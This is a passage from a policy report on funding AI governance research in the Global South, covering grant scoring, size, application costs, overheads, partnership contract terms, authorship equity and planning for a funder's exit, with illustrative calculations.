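Both winners change, although the reviewers' marks are identical. Most of the change comes from the weights. If the fund kept the weights in Rules A and only opened the competition to all five, the university centre and the think tank would still win. If it kept the strict eligibility rules but adopted the new weights, the provincial group would replace the university centre, and the think tank would keep its grant. The collective wins only if the fund makes both changes. A funder that relaxes its eligibility rules without changing its scoring weights may therefore get more applications but choose the same grantees.

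The margins are also thin. If all five applicants are eligible and the weights in Rules A apply, the think tank leads the researcher abroad by 1.5 points. With three reviewers, the researcher would have won the second grant if one reviewer had given the think tank two fewer marks for quality.

A graded lottery would make such accidents matter less. If each point scored under Rules B added ten percentage points to an applicant's chance of a grant, the provincial group would have a 97.5% chance, the collective 67.5%, the think tank 27.5%, the university centre 7.5% and the researcher abroad none. One more point would raise the think tank's chance to 35%. With a fixed cut-off, one more point would not change its result, but five more would guarantee it a grant.

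## Setting grant size and length, and counting the cost

Grants for responsible AI and related subjects, such as digital rights, range from about $4,000 to more than CAD 1 million. The Arab Council for the Social Sciences offered six grants of up to $4,000 for eight months of research on AI and society, according to fundsforNGOs' *Call for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April 2026 the Africa Digital Rights Fund shared $320,000 among 18 projects, an average of about $17,800 each, though only some of the projects concern AI (Kalemera 2026). Biometric Update's *Global Development Network launches $50K DPI inclusivity research grants* describes grants in a related field, the study of digital identity and payment systems. IDRC offered up to four AI4D grants of up to CAD 1 million each in 2025. It has also made larger grants, such as the CAD 1,749,700 that its *Governing responsible artificial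 intelligence and data* lists for a project in five countries of the Middle East and North Africa.

The table shows how many months of one researcher's pay each grant would cover if it had no other costs. The South African rate, about $3,100 a month, is the stipend in AI Safety South Africa's fellowship, which recruits internationally and may pay more than a local institute would. The Kenyan rate, $1,500 a month, is an assumption, and a fund should replace it with a quote from a Kenyan university. Canadian dollars are converted at an assumed rate of US$0.72. Some of these grants are for other regions, so the two rates serve as a common basis for comparison.

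| Grant | Size | Length | Months of pay, South Africa | Months of pay, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab Council for the Social Sciences | Up to $4,000 | 8 months | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Pulitzer Center microgrant | Up to $4,000 | Up to 7 months | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Datafication and Democracy Fund | Up to $8,000 | Within 2026 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Africa Digital Rights Fund | $17,800 on average | – | 5.7 | 11.9 |
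| Pulitzer Center team grant | Up to $20,000 | 4 to 6 months | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| Global Development Network | Up to $50,000 | 6 to 8 months | 16 | 33 |
| Science Granting Councils, per consortium member | CAD 50,000 to 300,000 | Up to 36 months | 12 to 70 | 24 to 144 |
| AI4D research project (2025) or laboratory (2021) | Up to CAD 1 million | Up to 36 months | 232 | 480 |
| IDRC project, Middle East and North Africa | CAD 1,749,700 | 30 months | 406 | 840 |

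The smallest grants can't cover a salary. Over eight months, $4,000 comes to $500 a month, which could pay for a lecturer's fieldwork if a university already pays the lecturer. The Arab Council accepts ongoing research as well as new projects, which suits a grant of this size. An organisation with no other income would do much of the work unpaid. The Pulitzer Center normally limits operations and staff time to 20% of its team grants, or $4,000 of the maximum grant, for a team of at least two people. It also accepts professional fees as a research expense, so the limit may be less strict than it appears.

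Large grants also shrink once partners divide them. An AI4D consortium can have five members. If they share CAD 1 million equally and each spends half its share on researchers, a South African member can employ one researcher at about two-thirds time for three years. A Kenyan member can employ one full time and another at one-third time. IDRC also tells applicants to budget for travel to AI4D's network meetings from the same grant.

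### How long a grant should last

Short grants work best when the evidence already exists. Many winners of the Pulitzer Center's 2025 microgrants planned to turn published journalism into workshops, guides or illustrated booklets, which a small team can do in seven months. Human Rights Myanmar proposed a statistical study of how Facebook's algorithms spread hate speech, a harder project with the same maximum grant.

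The Global Development Network asks for even more. Its teams have six to eight months to assess a national system using surveys, interviews and participatory methods, and to take the findings to policymakers. If ethics approval and hiring a survey firm take three months, a team with six months has only three left for the rest of the work.

Research offers little guidance on how long grants should be. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a study of centres of excellence, notes that very little is known about how the size and duration of funding affect later performance. However, an economic model in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates that more guaranteed funding would lead scientists to spend less time fundraising and about 25% more time on research. This estimate is for scientists in general, and AI policy researchers may respond differently.

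A practical way to set a grant's length is to add up the time needed for contracting and recruitment, approvals, the research itself, and the period when someone might use the findings. The last stage is the easiest to leave out. IDRC's 36-month limit includes final reporting, so a team that finishes its analysis in month 34 has almost no paid time to brief a regulator. A fund could hold back a tenth of the budget and release it if a ministry asks for help after the findings appear.

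Longer grants also have drawbacks. They tie up money that newcomers could have competed for, and a poor choice lasts longer. They also expose grantees to inflation and changes in exchange rates. If a grant is fixed in Canadian dollars and the local currency rises by 15%, a research team that pays local salaries loses about an eighth of its budget. An annual review and a small currency reserve would deal with most of these problems.

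### Many small grants or a few large ones

A fund with $240,000 could make 60 grants of $4,000 or pay for a third of one AI4D project at the maximum size. Fortin and Currie (2013) argue in *Big Science vs. Little Science* that concentrating money produces more in total only if each extra dollar to the same researcher achieves more than the one before. They tested this on Canadian university researchers in three disciplines, measuring impact over four years by articles, citations, the most-cited article and the number of highly cited articles. Impact rose only weakly with funding and generally at a falling rate, so researchers with large grants had less impact per dollar. Researchers who also had money from a second federal council were no more productive than those who did not.

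Later studies mostly agree. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) found that average citations soon levelled off as funding rose, and concluded that smaller grants to more researchers would probably yield more publications and citations overall. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that life science and medical researchers with larger grants produced more new topics, but the smallest grants produced the most per unit of money. Grant schemes for a wide range of researchers without outstanding records also did well on that measure. The study counted only lead researchers, so it may have missed work by the postdocs and collaborators whom large grants pay for.

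Requiring applicants to form a consortium may not spread a funder's money beyond the usual institutions. *Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grants* (2022) found that the top 20% of institutions won about 82% of collaborative awards, slightly more than their 79% of single-institution awards. Institutions with about 100 or more collaborative awards also tended to produce less per dollar than those with fewer, in collaborations of every size from two to five institutions.

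There are also serious arguments for concentrating funding. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists the main ones: a few scientists produce much of the best work, past performance predicts future performance fairly well, and small groups may lack the critical mass or shared equipment that some research needs. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* adds economies of scale. It studies China's main natural science foundation, which raised the average grant in its largest programme from 0.18 million yuan in 2001 to 0.72 million in 2020.

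None of these studies randomly assigned grant sizes. If funders give the most money to the ablest researchers, the figures overstate the benefit of large grants, and the true case for small ones is stronger. But if expensive experiments require more money, the figures understate the value of large grants. Citations are also a weak measure for a governance fund. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* warns that its results do not show that spreading money more evenly would be better for society.

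The larger problem in applying this research to inclusion funds is that their grantees may have no other money for salaries and overheads. A Canadian professor with a small grant usually already has a salary, an office and a finance department, but a new think tank in Nairobi may have to pay for all three from the grant. Below some size, the grant would leave nothing for research.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each grantee spends *F* dollars on contracts, accounts and reports before any research starts, and that the funder spends *M* dollars managing each grant. Suppose also that output rises with the square root of whatever remains, which is one way to write diminishing returns. A fund with budget *B* can then make *B* / (*s* + *M*) grants of size *s*, and its total output is

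*B* × √(*s* − *F*) / (*s* + *M*).

This is largest when *s* = 2*F* + *M*. For a lecturer whose university handles the paperwork, *F* and *M* might each be $1,000, so the best grant is $3,000. For a new organisation, *F* might be $20,000 and *M* $10,000, so the best grant is $50,000. All four inputs are invented, and a different curve would give a different rule. But the model shows how evidence for small grants can hold for universities and still mislead a fund that supports young organisations.

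Policy units have a clearer minimum, because a ministry needs an adviser who is reliably available. If supporting an employee costs about as much as their salary, one full-time adviser for two years costs roughly $149,000 at the South African rate and $72,000 at the Kenyan rate. A fund that can't afford that should probably support something other than a policy unit.

### What it costs to apply

Applicants' time is a cost of the fund, although it appears in nobody's accounts. The total is

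*N* × *h* × *w*,

where *N* is the number of applicants, *h* the hours each spends and *w* the cost of an hour. If each of the Pulitzer Center's 160 microgrant applications took 15 hours at $10 an hour, both assumptions, the applicants together spent $24,000. Divided among 13 awards, that is about $1,850 each, or nearly half of a $4,000 grant.

The same assumptions give these results for two other competitions. Data Privacy Brasil said only that the Datafication and Democracy Fund received "more than 80" proposals, so the fund's figure is a minimum.

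| Competition | Applicants | Awards | Applicants' cost per award | As a share of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center microgrants, 2025 | 160 | 13 | $1,850 | 46% |
| Datafication and Democracy Fund, 2026 | 80 | 9 | $1,330 | 17% |
| Africa Digital Rights Fund, April 2026 | 430 | 18 | $3,580 | 20% |

The estimated cost to applicants depends heavily on the hourly rate. The assumed Kenyan salary is a little over $9 an hour for a 160-hour month, close to the $10 used here. The South African stipend is about $19 an hour, and at that rate the microgrant applicants' cost per award would almost equal the grant.

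More applications can also raise the cost per award, even if the funder changes nothing. The Africa Digital Rights Fund received 130 applications in its eighth round and a record 430 in its tenth, according to Kalemera. With 18 awards, that increase raises the cost per award from about $1,080 to $3,580. The director of CIPESA, which runs the fund, attributes the record to changes in funding for digital rights and democracy in Africa. AI writing tools may have a similar effect elsewhere, since faster drafting makes it worthwhile for more groups to apply, which gives reviewers more to read.

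Some of the time spent applying is useful, because a rejected group can send its proposal to another funder and writing it may improve the project. Much of it is duplication, though. Research ICT Africa, one of AI4D's policy partners, is also among the 18 winners in Kalemera's list, so even a well-supported organisation was competing for small sums. Each grant also brings another set of reports. For a microgrant, the Pulitzer Center requires a financial report, a narrative report with evidence of results, and a blog post.

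A funder can use the formula in reverse to decide how long its form should be. To keep applicants' costs below a tenth of the money awarded, the hours per application must not exceed

0.1 × (success rate) × (grant size) / *w*.

The microgrants had a success rate of about 8%, which puts the limit at three and a quarter hours. That is enough time for a page of text and an outline budget. Only finalists would need to send recommendation letters. If all 160 applicants had spent three hours on a first form and 30 finalists had spent another 12 hours each, the cost per award would have fallen to about $650.

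$1,850 would be only about a quarter of one per cent of an AI4D grant of CAD 1 million, but large grants come with longer application forms. IDRC has not published how many groups answered its 2025 call. If 200 groups did, and each spent 80 hours on the 3,900-word concept note and its attachments, the cost would be $160,000, or $40,000 for each of four awards. That is still under 6% of the grant, so large grants do better on this measure even with a demanding application.

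### Overheads and how they add up

In the first year, 14% of the money FCDO spent on AI4D went outside the research budget, with 4.9% spent on delivery and 9.1% on indirect costs. Those indirect costs are 9.1% of total spending but 10% of all other spending, so a funder should always check which base a percentage uses.

Delivery takes a small share of the money but can still cost thousands of pounds per grant. If the same split applies to all £6.46 million that FCDO had paid out by April 2025, delivery cost about £316,000, or £9,300 for each of the 34 projects. Counting IDRC's own contribution to staff costs would raise this figure, but a first year also includes set-up work that later years do not. Even so, an agency with similar costs would spend more on managing a $4,000 grant than the grant is worth, so it needs a hub for grants of that size.

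A hub adds its own costs. Suppose a donor gives an agency $1 million, the agency follows AI4D's percentages, and all the research money goes to one hub. Western Research's *Indirect Costs*, a Canadian university's guide to sponsors' rates, lists IDRC's rate for grants as 13% of direct costs. Suppose also that the hub charges this rate on all its direct costs, including the money it passes on, and spends a tenth of its direct budget on choosing and supporting grantees.

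| Step | Amount | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's delivery and indirect costs (14%) | $140,000 | $860,000 |
| Hub's indirect costs (13% of direct costs) | $98,900 | $761,100 |
| Hub's selection and support (10% of direct costs) | $76,100 | $685,000 |
| Final grantees' indirect costs (13% of direct costs) | $78,800 | $606,200 |

Final grantees receive 68.5% of the donor's money, compared with 86% if there were no hub. They can spend 60.6% of the donor's money on the work itself. Each further intermediary on the same terms would take about a fifth of the money it received, so a second hub would reduce the final grants to about $545,500.

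The hub's share pays for Southern staff, who do some work that the agency would otherwise have to do at Canadian or British salaries. But the hub in this example earns $89,000 in overheads for passing money on. If it could charge the 13% only on its own selection and support costs, final grantees would receive $774,000, but the donor would have to pay separately for the contracts and audits that the extra grants require. MACP, an American foundation, limits a sub-grantee's indirect costs to 15% and tells grantees whose real rate is below the maximum to request only their real rate.

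Low caps on indirect costs leave grantees to cover the shortfall. In *Indirect costs*, Bianchi and Martinez (2024) compared the rates funders allow with the actual rates of eight think tanks and research networks, estimated from published accounts. Funders allowed 7% to 29%, while the organisations' own rates ran from 18% to 51%. The three based in Kenya had rates of 19%, 25% and 51%. Bianchi and Martinez warn against ranking the organisations by these figures because each calculates its costs differently. They work for On Think Tanks, which supports such organisations, but the accounts they used are public.

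A Kenyan organisation with a real rate of 25% and direct costs of $100,000 needs $25,000 for overheads. A 13% cap gives it $13,000, so it has to find $12,000 elsewhere. At a real rate of 51%, the gap is $38,000. Smaller organisations usually have higher rates because they spread an accountant's salary over fewer projects, so a fund that wants new partners will often meet this problem. Western Research applies 40% when a sponsor gives no guidance, so Canadian universities also lose money at 13%, but a large university can absorb that loss more easily than a group of five people.

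According to Bianchi and Martinez, think tanks then tend to relabel indirect costs as direct ones and conceal this from the funder. The funder sees a low overhead and learns nothing about the grantee's finances. It would do better to ask for audited accounts and pay the rate they support, up to a generous limit. 3ie (2021), which funds evaluations of development programmes, requires grantees to document their rate but still caps it at 10% for universities and 15% for most other nonprofits. It allows no overhead on equipment. AI funds should copy the equipment rule, because at 13% a $200,000 computing cluster would add $26,000 in overheads for a single purchase.

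Running a small-grants programme also has costs that no overhead rate covers. Ford Foundation's *To support setting up the Technology, Society and Learning* (2024) records $300,000 over two years for the Arab Council's programme on technology. The council's six AI grants come to at most $24,000. Ford's money ran out in March 2026, before applications for those grants closed, and it presumably paid for much else, so comparing the two sums does not give an overhead rate. The comparison does suggest that a donor who budgets only for the grants will leave the organiser short of money.

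### What a training place costs

AI Safety South Africa has published an unusually detailed budget for its three-month Cape Town fellowship on the safety of advanced AI. Its fundraising page on Manifund lists a cost of around $20,500 per fellow and each item's share of that total. The dollar amounts below are calculated from those shares.

| Item | Share | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
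| Accommodation, travel and meals | 19% | $3,895 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsorship | 8% | $1,640 |
| Office space and other operating costs | 6% | $1,230 |
| Reserve for unexpected costs | 6% | $1,230 |
| Retreat and memorabilia | 4% | $820 |
| Computing power | 2% | $410 |

Nearly two-thirds of the money pays the fellows or covers their living and travel costs. The 8% for fiscal sponsorship goes to another intermediary. Each month of a fellow's time costs about $6,800, more than twice the stipend, so halving the researcher-months in the table at the start of this section gives a more realistic idea of what a grant can buy.

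The computing budget of $410 per fellow could pay for small experiments with existing models but not for training a large one. The programme's budget has no separate line for the outside mentors. If their employers paid for their time, each place cost more than the budget shows, and a programme without similar connections might have to pay for supervision itself.

A fund could save money on local fellows, whose places would cost about $17,400 each without accommodation and travel. It could also save applicants' time. More than 1,000 people applied for what became ten places. If each spent five hours applying, and their time was worth $10 an hour, the applications took $50,000 worth of time. That is $5,000 per fellow, or about a quarter of the budget for a place.

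The organisers had funding for six fellows when they wrote the page, but wanted 12 to 15 so that each fellow would have more colleagues to learn from. The ten who took part would have cost about $205,000 at the planned rate. For a fund that cares about African careers, paying fellows to stay longer may matter more than enlarging the group. Keeping one fellow in Cape Town for another year at the same stipend would cost about $37,700 in pay alone, nearly twice the cost of the original place.

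## Running the partnership and planning for the funder's exit

A grant agreement determines who loses money if the exchange rate changes, a report is late or a minister objects. FCDO's *Accountable Grant Arrangement Template* (2025) and IDRC's *General Terms and Conditions of the Grant Agreement* (2020) show how aid agencies usually divide these risks. Both agencies can add special conditions to a grant, so applicants should treat the standard clauses as a starting point for negotiation.

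### Budget, payment and currency

In both forms, the organisation that signs must answer for the partners it pays, which gives it a reason to control them closely. UKRI's *International Science Partnerships Fund Grant Additional Conditions* (2025) gives the lead organisation six months from the start of a grant to put a collaboration agreement in place, so a Southern partner could work for half a year without written terms. A better rule would withhold the first payment until every partner has signed. FCDO's template bars the lead from stopping its partners working directly with FCDO or anyone else, a protection worth copying.

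FCDO does not normally pay before a grantee needs the money, and it wants a justification for any advance. An older form, the UK government's *Grant Contract* (2016), set payment three months in arrears. A group that spends $10,000 a month, claims at the end of each quarter and is paid a month later must cover up to $40,000 itself. At an assumed interest rate of 15%, borrowing the average shortfall of $25,000 would cost $3,750 a year, or about 3% of the group's spending, if a bank would lend to it at all. FCDO does make exceptions, such as its *Accountable Grant Arrangement* for the Ethiopia Peace Research Facility, worth up to £2.2 million, which provides for payment in advance.

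IDRC pays in advance, but each instalment depends on an acceptable report, and it holds back part of the grant until the final reports arrive. 3ie's *Grant Agreement Template* (2021) also lets 3ie withhold money if it has not accepted a report. A funder could keep this control without interrupting salaries by paying the next quarter's wages while it queries the last quarter's receipts.

Currency terms vary more. IDRC's *Managing funds* tells grantees to absorb exchange-rate changes as part of their contribution. IDRC considers extra money only in exceptional cases, towards the end of a project. 3ie covers no exchange losses. FCDO leaves day-to-day currency management to the grantee, but the two decide together how to handle significant gains or losses. A clearer rule would have the grantee absorb exchange losses of up to 5% of the grant and the funder cover the rest. If the local currency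 rose by 15% before IDRC had paid any of a CAD 1 million grant, and the grantee spent only in that currency, the grantee would lose CAD 50,000 and the funder would add CAD 100,000.

### Authorship, data and models

Neither agency's form sets rules for authorship, so partners often decide it when a paper is ready, by which point junior researchers have little leverage. *Advancing Equity for Global Health Author Teams within the Publishing Ecosystem* recommends discussing authorship early, agreeing on clear criteria and considering joint authorship. A grant agreement could name a lead author for each planned paper and require a review of that choice if someone else does the work.

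Under FCDO's template, the grantee owns the intellectual property in what it produces, including data, and FCDO gets an irrevocable licence to reproduce, sub-license or sell it. However, another clause makes FCDO the ultimate owner of all assets, including "information assets", until it approves a transfer. A dataset could fall under both clauses. The form has a space for exempting named information assets, and a group that creates datasets should use it.

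IDRC grantees own their equipment once it is delivered, but they need IDRC's consent to patent or license an invention, and must release their software as open source. If a grantee becomes insolvent, its rights in the project's outputs pass to IDRC. This could preserve a dataset after an organisation fails, but it could also take the dataset away from the community that supplied it.

IDRC also requires research outputs to carry a licence that allows commercial reuse with attribution. If that covers a collection of voice recordings, a company could train a product on them and would only have to credit the speakers. But restricting access to data can also hold back researchers in poorer countries. *The Power of Open Health Data* compared papers that cite four health-data repositories. Researchers in low- and middle-income countries were first authors of 43.8% of the papers citing MIMIC, an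 American hospital database, but only 4.1% of those citing All of Us, an American health research programme. The two differ in age and content as well as access rules, and the country group includes China, so openness may explain only part of the gap.

For an AI project, the agreement should state who keeps the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It should also let safety researchers share working attacks on a model with its developer and trusted evaluators without publishing them.

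### Publishing, and criticising a government

IDRC's open-access rule gives grantees a good basis for publishing unwelcome findings. The optional confidentiality section in FCDO's template is riskier because it treats whatever the parties develop during the project as confidential. Researchers should ask FCDO to delete the section or exempt their findings. Funding terms from the Mastercard Foundation require each side to keep the other's sensitive analyses and reports confidential until five years after the agreement ends. A grantee signing such terms should check who owns the reports it writes.

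Grant terms create further risks for partners who criticise governments. FCDO can end a grant at once, and recover money already paid, after an event "capable of damaging" its reputation or the project's. A minister's public attack on a report could arguably qualify. IDRC requires grantees to obey national law and promise that, to the best of their knowledge, their outputs contain nothing unlawful or defamatory. In a country where insulting officials is a crime, a grantee might break that promise by publishing an accurate report on police facial recognition. Agencies need some clauses like these to deal with fraud and recklessness, but they could add that publishing accurate research in good faith is not a breach, even if a government objects.

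FCDO makes grantees responsible for their staff's security and does not normally pay for project-specific insurance against injury or death. Grantees can leave out FCDO's logo for safety reasons, but the clause that lets FCDO publish the agreement on its website has no safety exception. A fund that pays for audits of police or welfare systems should budget for legal defence, secure equipment and temporary relocation. It should also let the researchers decide whether to publish their names.

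The fair versions below cost the funder more money or control. The unfair ones are composites, and no single agreement contains them all.

| Clause | Unfair version | Fair version |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and budget | The Northern lead drafts its partners' contracts after work begins | All partners see the full budget and sign before the first payment |
| Payment | In arrears, and stopped by any query | Quarterly in advance, with salaries protected during queries |
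| Currency | The grantee bears every loss | The grantee bears the first 5% and the funder the rest |
| Authorship | The project leader decides at submission | Written criteria, named lead authors and a review if roles change |
| Data and models | The Northern partner stores and licenses them | The Southern partner has a full copy and an equal say over commercial use |
| Publication | The funder must approve the text | The funder can comment by a fixed date but cannot veto |
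| Criticism of governments | Any harm to the funder's reputation can end the grant | Accurate research is protected and the budget includes legal help |
| Disputes | Arbitration in the funder's capital, with costs shared | Online mediation first, at the funder's expense |

### What the fairness codes require

The TRUST Code, formally the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, came out of a European project in 2018. It aims to prevent "ethics dumping", in which researchers do abroad what an ethics committee would forbid at home. Its 23 articles are based on fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under the code, researchers must decide with local partners whether a study is relevant. Where possible, they must include local researchers in its design, data ownership, intellectual property and authorship. They must also seek local ethical review, report findings back to communities,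 and pay interpreters and coordinators fairly.

The Cape Town Statement grew out of the 2022 World Conference on Research Integrity. It treats an unfair partnership as a failure of research integrity, alongside more familiar failures such as fabricating data. Its 20 recommendations also address funders, universities and journals, and call for diverse teams and fair treatment from the time a project is conceived.

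Both documents are voluntary unless a funder writes them into its agreements, and phrases such as "where possible" leave room for excuses. A fund could check whether the documents are being followed by privately asking each Southern partner, before the second payment, what that partner has changed in the research plan.

### How unfair partnerships show

When an agenda was written without the Southern partner, the dates usually show it, because the partner received a nearly finished proposal shortly before the deadline, along with a request for a letter of support. Small planning grants would help by paying partners to choose the research question together. The British Academy's *Equitable Partnerships Workshops Follow-on Funding awards 2025* (2025) include £29,638 for the University of Cape Town to run three workshops on the unfairness that arises while partners write proposals.

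When Southern partners only collect data, this is often visible in the budget, which pays for interviewers and travel in the South and for analysts in the North. In AI research, the equivalent is a team in Nairobi labelling harmful prompts for a test that a team in London designed and will publish. *Global surgery research* says it is mostly reasonable for universities in rich countries to analyse the data, but that funders should make research training for Southern institutions a condition of the money. A stricter fund could require at least one paid analyst at each partner.

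Signs of staff loss include vacant posts and one senior researcher leading several projects at once. Better-paid employers include other grantees as well as technology companies. The Cape Town fellowship's stipend, for example, is about twice the Kenyan salary assumed earlier. There appear to be no published figures on how many researchers leave these programmes, although IDRC asks for staffing changes in its progress reports and could compile them. A researcher who leaves to join a data protection authority may do more for AI governance there.

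Retention bonuses must prevent many departures to be worth the money. For someone earning $1,500 a month, a bonus of 10% of two years' pay, paid at the end of the second year, costs $3,600. Assuming that replacing someone wastes six months' pay, or $9,000, the bonus pays for itself only if it prevents about two departures for every five people offered it. Telling staff six months before their contracts end whether the grant will continue costs almost nothing and removes one common reason to leave.

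Two signs of excessive reporting are that researchers spend paid research time on forms and that corrections delay payments. Under FCDO's template, partners submit progress reports, annual summaries on equality and on climate, audited accounts, an asset inventory, a risk register and a map of everyone who receives money further down the chain. IDRC asks for an explanation of every variance above 10%. If reporting takes one employee four days a month, it costs $3,600 a year at the Kenyan rate. That is 7% of a $50,000 one-year grant but 45% of an $8,000 one.

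Funders can also burden each other. When planning AI4D's work in Asia, FCDO and IDRC split the budget so that each pays the full cost of particular items, because otherwise every project would need financial approval from both. Funders that share a grantee could do the same, or accept the same annual report.

### What authorship studies have counted

Most counts of authorship in North–South research come from health and biology, where the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has usually led the team. *Global health collaborative research* describes a review of 7,100 articles on health research in Africa, of which 52.9% had a local first author and 13.5% had no African author. Africans were least represented in collaborations with Americans, Canadians and Europeans, and most represented in partnerships between Southern countries.

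Southern researchers are often named on a paper without being its first or last author. *Cancer research across Africa* found that researchers based in sub-Saharan Africa were first authors on 42% of 5,303 international papers and last authors on 30%. *Ethical Principles and Practices in HIV Acquisition Research in Humanitarian Crises* examined 36 studies in low- and middle-income countries. Of these studies, 92% had an author from such a country, but authors from rich countries were first on 67% and last on 78%. A rule that every paper must have a Southern co-author would therefore change little.

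Even well-organised partnerships show the pattern. *Authorship inequalities in global health research* covers 313 articles from an HIV collaboration led by South African and Swiss investigators. Of the articles with Southern African data, 95.5% included authors from every participating country. Yet the odds of being first or last author were about a fifth as high for researchers from the poorer countries as for those from rich countries. Authorship is also unequal within Africa. *Imbalances in authorship, geographic and institutional contexts, and funding sources in research* reviewed 45 articles on gender and reproductive health in Africa and found that 22% of first authors were South African and 11% came from the rest of the continent.

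Who leads a study seems to affect who else is an author. *Toward a Global Science of Conservation Genomics* found that in studies sampling only in the Global South, 21% of co-authors were local when a Northern researcher was first author, compared with 65% when a Southern researcher was. *Assessing patterns of authorship of low- and middle-income countries* found that 40% of 275 articles on company-run cancer trials spanning rich and middle-income countries had no author from a middle-income country.

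None of these percentages proves that a team denied someone credit. *Gendered male and high-income country authors dominate publication* acknowledges that its method, like those of two similar studies, could not establish how teams decided author order. Summaries of this research also need checking. *Global health collaborative research* reports that 86% of 786,779 publications had first authors from low- and middle-income countries. *Global surgery research* gives the same percentage for publications with at least one author from these countries in any position, which is a much weaker result.

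AI policy research may follow different authorship customs, since economists often list authors alphabetically and think tanks sometimes publish under the organisation's name. A fund would learn more by asking each team for a short record of who chose the question, collected the data, analysed it and wrote the text, then comparing that record with the author list.

### When a funder leaves

The US government froze foreign aid in January 2025. An AI4D page archived that February still named USAID as an additional funder of the programme's second phase. By April, FCDO was describing USAID's involvement in the funders' group as "previous" and its contribution to a computing project as dating from before the agency's "restructure". The US government closed USAID as a separate agency in July.

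No public account appears to show how much USAID had promised to joint AI projects, how much it paid or which grantees lost money. The closest evidence is that the Africa Digital Rights Fund received a record number of applications in 2026. This suggests that many groups were looking for money, but it does not show how many had lost a grant or closed.

AI4D's change from Swedish to British funding went better. Of the 34 projects in the second phase's first year, 15 came from the first phase, and grantees reported a smooth transition without a major change of direction. They were reporting to the agency that now funded them, which gave them a reason to be positive. Still, IDRC managed both phases, which probably spared grantees a new set of contacts and forms.

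Britain is now cutting its own aid, from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. An impact assessment by FCDO (2026) put the reductions at 44% for research and development and about 42% for centrally managed programmes, though most decisions on individual programmes were not final. Bond, a network of British aid charities, calculates in *ODA allocations for 2026 onwards show the grim reality* (2026) that bilateral aid to Africa will be 56% lower in 2028/29 than in 2024/25. According to ICAI, aid to 11 countries will fall to £5 million a year each, including Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, which all host AI4D laboratories. These cuts need not affect AI4D itself, but they leave British embassies less money for related work.

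FCDO has allocated £70 million to its Global Tech directorate, spread almost evenly over three years. Comparing that total with its £53 million pledge to AI4D overstates the pressure on the budget, because the pledge covers five years and FCDO had paid part of it before the three-year period began. If FCDO spreads the £46.5 million that remained in April 2025 evenly over four years, AI4D will need about £35 million in the three-year period. That is half the allocation, close to Vota's estimate, if the money comes from that budget line at all.

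FCDO does not appear to have announced any cut to AI4D. But the programme's Asian observatory, led by LIRNEasia, started a month before FCDO published its 2026/27 aid allocations, so the launch is only weak evidence that the pledge is safe. The ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026) also promises a shift from grants to expertise and leaves all future plans open to revision.

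The standard agreements give grantees little protection when a funder leaves. FCDO's template lets either side end the agreement with three months' notice, and FCDO does not pay the costs of ending staff or partner contracts. IDRC's obligations depend on money from Canada's parliament and other donors, under a clause that sets no notice period. AI4D's grantees have their agreements with IDRC, so IDRC could invoke that clause if Britain cut its funding.

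### Planning and paying for an exit

A funder should plan its exit when it designs the grant, while it still has money to pay for a good one. The costs below are illustrative and assume a policy unit that spends $150,000 a year under a three-year grant of $450,000.

| Measure | What the funder promises | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Six months instead of three | $37,500, only if it leaves early | A public agency may not be able to bind its government |
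| Closing costs | Two months' spending for severance, data storage and final papers | $25,000 | It ends the work decently but does not save it |
| Reserve | Three months' spending, which the grantee keeps | $37,500 | Many project grants do not allow it |
| Taper | Two more years, at $100,000 and then $50,000 | $150,000 | It prolongs the decline if no other income appears |
| Bridge | Half the usual budget for six months while another funder decides | $37,500 | Other funders may be cutting too |

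The reserve and closing costs together add 14% to the grant. With $4.5 million, a fund could support ten such units without them, or eight with them and have $400,000 left over. The two units that miss out will never know that the policy was the reason, so the funder should weigh their loss openly. It could pay closing costs in every grant and keep the reserve for organisations with little other income.

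Aid agencies find it particularly hard to fund a partner's reserves. FCDO reclaims unspent money, and IDRC wants unused funds back within 60 days of the end of the work. A foundation that co-funds the same organisation could pay for the reserve while the agency pays for the project.

Tapering suits a group that can sell training or win other grants, but it works less well for a critic of government surveillance, since the ministry is unlikely to become a customer. A funder can avoid the extra $150,000 by spreading the original grant over five years, for example as $150,000, $150,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $25,000. The unit then has to start replacing income in its third year.

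Bridge funding works best when the funders have different reasons to cut. According to FCDO's impact assessment, cuts by other donors may limit anyone's ability to fill the gaps Britain leaves. A second aid agency is therefore a weak backup for the first, and a private foundation may be better. If the grantee agrees, the departing funder can help by sharing its financial checks and evaluations with possible successors.

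Equipment and data also need an owner after the grant. FCDO keeps ultimate ownership of a project's assets until it approves a transfer, and it asks the grantee for a disposal plan at least 14 days before the project ends. A laboratory that runs its own servers needs more than two weeks to find someone to pay for electricity and repairs. The agreement should transfer the servers at the start, or at least name the new owner and the transfer date.

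## What evaluations of such funds have found

Three evaluations come closest to showing what such funds have achieved, though none of the programmes they covered was mainly about the safety of advanced AI. Consultants studied an American fund for AI ethics as it closed, FCDO reviewed the first year of AI4D's second phase, and an outside team followed a ten-year programme of core funding for think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The think tanks worked on social and economic policy in general, but the evaluation of their programme is the most thorough of the three.

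### A $23 million fund for AI ethics

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative ran from 2017 to 2022. The foundation Luminate and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each gave $10 million, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab hosted the fund and were its largest grantees. The founding documents promised a community that would cross national borders, so inclusion was one of several aims.

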